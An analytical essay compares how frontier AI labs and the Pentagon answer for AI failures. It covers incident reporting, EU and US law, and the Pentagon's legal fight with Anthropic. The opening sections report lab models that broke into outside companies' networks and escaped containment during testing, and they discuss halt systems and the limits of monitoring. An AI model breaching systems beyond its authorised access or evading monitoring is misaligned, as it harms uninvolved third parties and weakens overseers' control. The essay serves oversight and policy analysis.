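The models mistook a real company's network for part of an exercise, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave well only when it detects a test. The case somewhat resembles Minab. In both, people had supplied a false description ("simulation" in one, "military target" in the other), and good evidence against it was available but had no effect.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. That is mildly encouraging, because staff are much more likely to catch a model that acts openly. But the break-ins still happened, so monitoring either missed them or caught them too late. British government testers also reported a separate incident.

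Anthropic was not the only lab with this problem. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The models broke into organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test, so the incidents harmed third parties, as a stray weapon does, though they aren't known to have injured anyone. They also disrupted Anthropic's own work, because it paused some of its training. Within weeks, Anthropic published an account that was critical of its own models, whereas the Pentagon has yet to publish any findings on Minab. However, Anthropic chose what to include, and outsiders can't compare its account with the full logs.

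### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The announcement followed its research model's break-in in July and came while the company was warning about Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

Those measures didn't solve the whole problem. On 20 September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This pause was broader than the first and lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

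OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes what had changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. No comparable figure is public for any military AI system, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had only about a minute to decide.

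Thirty-five seconds is still a long time for software. If 10,000 agents were working on a problem, as on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, and each acted once every ten seconds, they could take another 35,000 actions before the system stopped them all. The larger limitation is that the 35 seconds start with the order, so if nobody notices the problem for an hour, the halt system doesn't help during that hour.

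OpenAI's executives had the power to stop the work and used it, even though expensive computers sat idle or did less valuable work while rivals could keep training. The American military doesn't appear to have paused its campaign after Minab. An army at war can't simply stop for 11 days, because the enemy would keep fighting. But Central Command could have suspended attacks on targets with old intelligence until someone had checked them, while continuing the rest. It hasn't publicly said that it did this.

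The lab's freedom to stop also has a weakness. The same people decided whether to pause and when the new protections were good enough to resume.

### Existing duties to watch systems in use

Directive 3000.09 and the test manual require the Pentagon to monitor fielded systems and retest them when they change. The Pentagon's law-of-war policy also requires personnel to report possible violations up the chain of command.

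These duties don't cover the many failures that aren't crimes. If an operator stopped the tank-hunting drone just before it attacked a combine harvester, the programme might fix the problem without telling the team working on a similar recogniser for the Navy. GAO's inquiry suggests that monitoring is also inconsistent in practice.

Labs also promise to monitor their models, and some civilian laws require them to report incidents. Congress is considering two new systems within the Pentagon in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

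The Senate committee's draft would create an incident repository that, according to the Arms Control Association, would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the draft's rule on recording how weapons choose targets also covered software such as Maven, investigators could find out fairly quickly what part the software had played in a strike like the one in Minab.

The House proposal describes the process in more detail. Section 1501 of a subcommittee text from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create one reporting programme for the whole department, covering AI systems from development to operation. An incident would be any event in which an AI system does one of the following:

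- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- makes a mission materially less effective or reliable, either in real use or in realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The fourth category would cover the incident in which the drone nearly attacked the harvester. Staff would also have to report vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an enemy could exploit or that could cause unsafe behaviour, even if no incident has occurred yet.

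A designated official would sort each report according to whether it needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For the most serious group, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that the fixes were in place before it continued operational use. This power to stop a system would be stronger than anything in the current monitoring rules. For a problem within one programme, the official would only coordinate whatever response the secretary considered appropriate. A lot would therefore depend on how the official classified a failure, and classifying it as serious could take a popular weapon away from troops during a war.

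The text would also give service members, civilian employees and contractors a protected channel for reports made in good faith, and the department couldn't punish them or penalise their contracts because of the report alone. This matters because the first person to see a fault is often junior or works for a company that wants more contracts.

It is less clear that the programme would have caught the cause of Minab. If a targeting system had passed on a label years out of date, the software would have worked as designed and the error would have been in the data. Officials could argue either way about whether the AI had caused the harm. An analyst who doubted a target but had no complaint about the software might not be able to use the protected channel. Patriot is an easier case because its computer clearly misclassified the aircraft.

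The House text would require annual reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031, giving the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrections made. The reports would be unclassified but could include a classified annex, and the department would not have to publish them. As of early December, neither proposal was known to have become law.

### Why the published cases can't give a failure rate

The number of incidents an institution discloses depends on how much it publishes as well as how often its systems fail. Suppose one organisation has ten serious incidents and publishes eight, while another has 100 and publishes four. The first will look twice as dangerous, although it had a tenth as many incidents. Nobody outside these institutions knows what share of incidents they publish, or how many tests and missions the incidents came from.

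The military has some good reasons to keep failures secret, since a detailed report on how software picks the wrong target could help an enemy fool it. Other strong reasons have more to do with embarrassment. The New York Times obtained a hidden Pentagon archive of the air war in the Middle East, with cases in which American forces mistook a child for a heavy object and a family's car for a bomb. None of the deadly failures it described led to a finding of wrongdoing. In November 2026, The Intercept was suing to obtain the military's count of casualties from the Iran war (Valdez, 2026, *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist*).

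The public may learn about a strike without learning whether AI played a role in it. Airwars and The Independent had to ask the military whether AI caused the error in a February 2024 strike that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

Labs have more mixed incentives. A company that reports its own failures may earn trust, and a story about a model that can break into networks also advertises the model's abilities. But the same story can worry customers and investors, or help a victim sue. Anthropic has published more about these incidents than some of its rivals, which may mean it had more of them, looked harder for them or was more willing to disclose them.

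Some military failures are harder to hide because they leave physical evidence. When a school is bombed, satellites can photograph the ruins, and families know who died. When a model misbehaves inside a lab's own network, the only record may be a log that the company controls, and outsiders may never notice if its effects stay inside that network.

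## What outside law can compel

A lab that does not report a serious failure may now be breaking the law. It risks a very large fine in the European Union and a small one in California. A Pentagon programme that ignores the test manual answers mostly to the Pentagon, although Congress can cut its budget and, in extreme cases, a court can send someone to prison.

### Europe's rules for the most powerful models

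The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties for model developers on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes systemic risks as dangers that come from a model's most advanced abilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or society as a whole. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The leading labs passed that figure years ago. The European Commission can also designate a model itself.

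A lab with a model in this class has four main duties, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
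- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. It gives a lab two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under Article 55, a lab that rejects the code has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

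These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and test a model, with outside experts if it wants them. The Commission can also order a lab to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. The operational test office can delay full-rate production of a weapon until it has reported, but it cannot take a weapon out of service.

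The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it applies to every large lab. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, even if the model is safe.

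### The first European cases

The labs' containment failures are the first test of these powers. In October, the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission could open them in December or wait until January. On 6 December, the Commission was officially still studying the companies' replies.

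The Commission may have trouble showing that the EU AI Act applies. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Both companies' models escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such incidents.

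The Commission can reasonably answer that a lab's duty to assess systemic risk explicitly includes risks from *development*. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is strongest if the company was already selling the model, or preparing to sell it, when it ran the test, and much weaker for a research model that nobody meant to release. If the lawyers are right about such research models, the Act does not cover the stage that OpenAI itself describes as riskier, in some respects, than public use.

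### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law that can hold a lab to its own safety framework. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each developer must publish a framework and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

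New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar after amendments in early 2026. It creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lab must make public | A summary of its training content; most safety documents go only to regulators | Its safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as California |
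| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek it | The Commission | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

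California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The Claude models that broke into outside companies are not known to have injured anyone, and Anthropic found no concealment. On a plain reading, the company might not have had to report those break-ins to California.

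A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to hold a lab to its framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

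SB 53 also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, because the state can fine a company that promises to pause at a stated threshold and then doesn't. A promise to "strongly consider" a pause is much harder to break. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab can't claim to have run tests that it skipped.

### Federal law and pre-emption

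By the autumn of 2026, Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier models. A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would go much further than the state laws. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before release, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day they didn't comply. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

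The more immediate question is whether the federal government will override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Negotiators dropped another attempt shortly before Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the 2027 defence bill could include a third. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

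There are decent arguments for one national standard. A lab would have a single set of deadlines to meet, and voters in Ohio may reasonably ask why California should write their rules. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no US statute would deal specifically with American labs' safety frameworks. Some general laws would still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about a serious risk.

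### Why these laws stop at the barracks gate

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private manufacturer. The Act's preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and that international law is better suited to regulating military operations.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act wouldn't cover the tank-hunting drone if a European army bought it. If the same army subscribed to a language model that the public also uses, the lab would still have to meet its European duties for that model, though the officers' use of it to choose targets would be exempt.

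SB 53 regulates developers, so it has no comparable gap for a lab that sells to the Pentagon. But California can't set rules for a federal weapons programme, because the Constitution bars states from controlling federal operations.

### Suing over a broken directive

Directive 3000.09 binds Pentagon officials but gives outsiders no right to sue if those officials violate it. Courts sometimes make an agency follow its own rules, mainly when those rules protect the rights of the person suing. A campaign group that thought three officials had approved a drone without proper evidence would struggle to show that the decision had injured it, and would need documents that are probably secret. American law on court review of agencies also excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime.

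People who have clearly suffered an injury don't do much better. In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies involved in making Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. The government hadn't consented to suits over wartime combat, and the court thought claims against the manufacturers would interfere with that immunity. American soldiers generally can't sue the government over injuries from their service either, so a tank crew that the drone hit by mistake would do no better.

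A lab has no such protection against civilians. If its model breaks into a company's systems, the company can sue under ordinary law, and Bot Mutiny's list of incidents with OpenAI's agents already includes a Hugging Face lawsuit.

### What Congress can do to the Pentagon

Congress can forbid the Pentagon from buying particular products. Basumallik and colleagues note that the 2019 defence act effectively banned equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and that the 2026 act did the same for AI products such as DeepSeek. Congress can also withhold money until officials cooperate. The 2026 act held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the defence committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

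Reporting duties are more common and much easier to satisfy. Examples include the 30-day notices of waivers and the report due to Congress by 31 January 2027 from the AI Futures Steering Committee, which the 2026 act created to prepare the Pentagon for AI that might match people at most tasks. The committee has to meet only once every three months, and Congress gave it no staff or budget. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by 1 April, but by the end of June there was no public sign that it had. Missing such a deadline carries no automatic penalty. A member of Congress has to notice and care enough to send letters, as Senator Jim Banks did in March.

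The same act applies to labs through their contracts. It requires the Pentagon to develop standards for protecting AI systems from risks such as insider threats and poisoned training data, and then to apply those standards to AI contractors. A lab that wants Pentagon contracts would have to comply, regardless of what the voluntary parts of its own framework allow.

### After an unlawful attack

Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and owes compensation for them, but collecting the money is difficult. Iran took the *Vincennes* case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The court can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance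 in the 1980s.

Individuals can also face prison. American military courts can try service members for unlawful killings, and federal law makes grave violations of the law of war a crime. Commanders may be liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. But war crimes generally require intent, or on some readings recklessness, so an honest mistake isn't enough. This is a major reason the deadly errors in Kabul and at the Afghan hospital led to no criminal charges. The International Criminal Court is of little help in the case of the Minab school, since neither Iran nor the United States has joined it.

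Software makes intent even harder to prove. The engineer who retrained a drone's recognition software may know nothing about the village the drone later attacked, and the commander who launched it may not know the software was retrained. Both could have been careless without committing a crime.

### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could at least ban some weapons outright. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it will be binding.

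Most countries wanted more. In October, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). About 100 supported binding rules at the conference, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

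Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text grew weaker during the last night. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding agreement. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

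The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Both reactions are fair. A fixed period for drafting is some progress, but a country that opposed binding rules in 2026 can block them again in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could do so without Russian or American consent, but the treaty wouldn't bind either country unless it joined, and neither has joined the two earlier treaties.

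### One undocumented change, twice

Suppose an engineer at a lab retrains a released language model to make it better at programming, then puts the new version online without recording the change or repeating the cyberattack tests that the lab's framework requires. Suppose also that an engineer at a defence contractor sends the retrained recogniser that confuses combine harvesters with tanks to drones the Army has already fielded. Nobody has recorded or tested that change either, and neither update has hurt anyone so far.

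The lab is already exposed to legal penalties, even if no customer has used the model to attack a network. If its revenue is $30 billion a year, the Commission could fine it up to $900 million, or about 11 days' revenue, but would have to prove negligence or intent. California could seek $1 million for each violation, or about 18 minutes' revenue.

No outside regulator can fine the Army. Directive 3000.09 requires testing after such a change, so the Army could remove the programme manager, and a soldier who disobeyed a direct order to test the update could face a court-martial. Congress could cut the programme's funding, but it might never hear of the change, because the duty to notify it covers waivers and nobody here asked for one.

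The contractor faces more legal risk. If it falsely told the Army that it had tested the update and then billed for it, it could be sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. Damages are three times the government's loss, so a worthless $2 million update could cost the company $6 million plus penalties.

| Who might act | Against the lab | Against the weapons programme |
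|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The Commission and California, with New York from 2027 | None |
| The customer | Can cancel or sue over a broken contract | The Pentagon can cancel the contract, and the government can sue the contractor for fraud |
| Congress | Can hold hearings or pass a new law | Can also cut the programme's funding |
| People injured later | Can sue, if they can show that the change caused the harm | Usually can't sue the government over a wartime attack, and may not be able to sue the manufacturer |
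| Criminal prosecutors | Can charge staff who committed fraud or another ordinary crime | Can also bring military or war-crimes charges, but seldom over an honest mistake |

In both cases, one of the engineer's colleagues is the most likely person to reveal the change. SB 53 protects certain lab employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The False Claims Act goes further by letting an insider sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

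## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract can restrict the customer as well as the supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over two restrictions the company had placed on military use of its Claude models, and Anthropic sued.

### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

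Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. Military users could, for example, analyse foreign intelligence with Claude and use it in offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. After it delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it couldn't see what users typed, change the model or switch it off. A monitor inside Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous drone, Anthropic might not have known until the press reported it.

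### From "all lawful uses" to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo ordered officials to put similar wording, "any lawful use", into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

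A second quarrel worsened the dispute after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, still wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

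Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened otherwise to either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential to them.

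Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

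The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still in military use.

Afterwards, on 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

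### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use |
| Court | Judge Rita Lin, federal district court in San Francisco | Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
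| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The government originally argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It backed away from this argument when Anthropic produced evidence that the company couldn't access deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its only remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment.

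She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own regulations. They require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He produced it one business day after his boss had announced the conclusion, so it wasn't much of a check.

The appeals court saw the risk differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon would eventually need an update, and the updated model might refuse a task during an operation. The majority thought the law covered this risk even if the company's motives were good. It also rejected the retaliation claim. In the passages reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*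 (2026), Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025, and acted only when the company rejected a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes her argument that the other items in the law's list, such as sabotage, show that "manipulate" refers to something subversive and deceptive. Her reading seems more natural, because stating restrictions in a contract is quite different from hiding a fault in the code. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

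Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. Lin struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still bars Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, including the parts that contractors supply. A defence company could therefore let its accountants use Claude, but couldn't build it into software for the Army.

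Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which it had lost. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was publicly known by early December.

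### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon agreement on 28 February. Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI also announced three "red lines" against using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making certain high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound almost the same as Anthropic's limits.

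The contract wording on weapons is much narrower. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". It then cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing under realistic conditions before deployment.

That clause may forbid very little, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control of each attack. If the three officials approved the tank-hunting drone, the clause would not obviously stop the Army from putting an OpenAI model in it.

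OpenAI's terms add some protection in other ways. The company said they refer to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a looser directive wouldn't loosen the contract. This could matter a lot because the directive is overdue for a rewrite. But it isn't clear that the published wording achieves this, since citing a document by its date doesn't necessarily commit the company to following that version after it is replaced. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, although a cloud model could still direct a whole fleet while the links worked. In early March, after criticism, the company added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

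In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his assessment isn't neutral. Still, his complaint fits the weapons clause better than the cloud-only restriction.

Less is public about the other suppliers. News reports in February said Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Google's Gemini is also on the Pentagon's portal, and since Hegseth's memo requires the wording in every AI contract, Google has presumably accepted it too. None of Google's terms are known to mention Directive 3000.09.

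### What each set of rules forbids

Anthropic banned two uses outright and set no conditions on the rest, while Pentagon policy allows almost all uses, some of them with conditions.

| Possible use | Anthropic's terms | Pentagon policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude controls a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Forbidden, however well it performs | Allowed after legal review, testing and two senior approvals |
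| Claude suggests targets and an officer approves each one | Not covered by either limit | Allowed without senior review |
| Claude combines location and browsing records on millions of Americans | Forbidden if it amounts to mass surveillance | Outside Directive 3000.09; privacy and intelligence law applies |
| The Pentagon replaces one version of Claude with another | No testing required of the customer | Testing after changes if Claude is part of a weapon covered by the directive |

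Anthropic's limit on autonomous attack was stricter than the Pentagon's directive because it had no exemptions and no waiver for urgent military need. But it was also less precise. The directive defines an autonomous weapon and distinguishes defensive systems from offensive ones, while it is debatable whether Anthropic's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a ship's automatic defence against missiles.

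Pentagon policy calls for many things that a usage policy doesn't, such as operator training and tests against enemy countermeasures. A customer could follow Anthropic's terms while using Claude in a badly tested planning tool. In practice, the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before approving it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

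The row about suggested targets matters most because it is closest to what the military reportedly did with Claude in Iran. Neither Anthropic's limits nor the senior review applied to that use. The two institutions spent months fighting over fully autonomous weapons, though nobody has shown that the Pentagon was about to build them with Claude. They argued much less about suggested targets, which were already shaping decisions about whom to attack.

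### The case for the chain of command

The government's argument begins with democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that can bind him by law, but they do not elect Anthropic's board. The appeals court's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risk of a model that refuses against the risk of one that picks the wrong target.

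There are also practical reasons. A commander has to know in advance what a tool will do, but terms such as "mass surveillance" are imprecise, and a supplier may interpret them differently from the officer using the software. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. That would be absurd during a missile attack. Five suppliers could also impose five sets of rules, and a plan that combined their models would have to satisfy all of them.

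Not every supplier's restrictions would be humane. If a cautious company may limit how the army fights, so may a company whose owner dislikes an ally and doesn't want his software to help defend it. People who admire Anthropic's limits might oppose a restriction like that.

This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon insist on its terms and walk away if it can't get them. Amodei didn't dispute that. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument does much less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic at all. The appeals court had a better reason for the narrower ban, because checking each contractor's every use of Claude would be slow, expensive and uncertain.

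The Pentagon's promise to do only what is lawful is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive some of the rules that promise covers.

### The case for the developer

In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how "these particular models behave", including the ways they fail, and not from second-guessing military expertise. Manufacturers routinely set limits on this basis. A crane company, for example, states a maximum load, and a builder who wants to lift more can't demand that the company raise it.

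The argument is stronger for language models than for cranes because the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI leaves out generative AI. Officials therefore have no settled method for testing whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and the developer's own evidence may be the best available. If the developer thinks the model isn't ready, a buyer should at least want to know why before overruling it.

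Amodei argued that surveillance law is out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. When analysts had to read such records themselves, they could follow only a limited number of people. A model could go through the records of the whole country, and Congress never decided whether to allow this.

A company can also decline work it thinks is wrong. Other suppliers were available, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the country undefended.

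The reliability argument supports a test but not an indefinite ban. Anthropic could have proposed an error rate at which it would agree to autonomous use. It did take a partial step by offering to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable. The surveillance limit rests mainly on a political judgment about privacy. Anthropic has no special authority on that question, but it is free, like anyone else, to refuse to take part.

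These arguments are largely compatible. An elected government can decide which weapons its forces use while a company decides what to sell them. Lin accepted both points when she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The failed negotiation became a constitutional case because the government punished Anthropic.

### NSPM-11 and the fear of a kill switch

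The White House addressed the Pentagon's original fear in its June memorandum, NSPM-11, which bars vendors from disabling or altering AI systems without the government's approval. A lab that came to oppose a war, for example, would need approval to withdraw a model that officers were using to schedule supply flights. It would also need approval to update the model so that it refused more requests.

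The rule's effect depends on where the model runs. Anthropic couldn't have altered a deployed Claude Gov model, so the rule changes little for that kind of arrangement. It has a real effect when a lab runs a model on servers it controls, because the lab could otherwise change the model overnight.

The rule is partly a safety measure, because an unannounced update can break a system that testers have already approved, as with the recogniser that learned to mistake combine harvesters for tanks. But the rule could also delay repairs. OpenAI said in February that it would keep full discretion over its safety filters. If it discovered during a campaign that attackers could trick its model into revealing secrets, it would want to tighten those filters within hours, but on a plain reading of the rule it would need permission.

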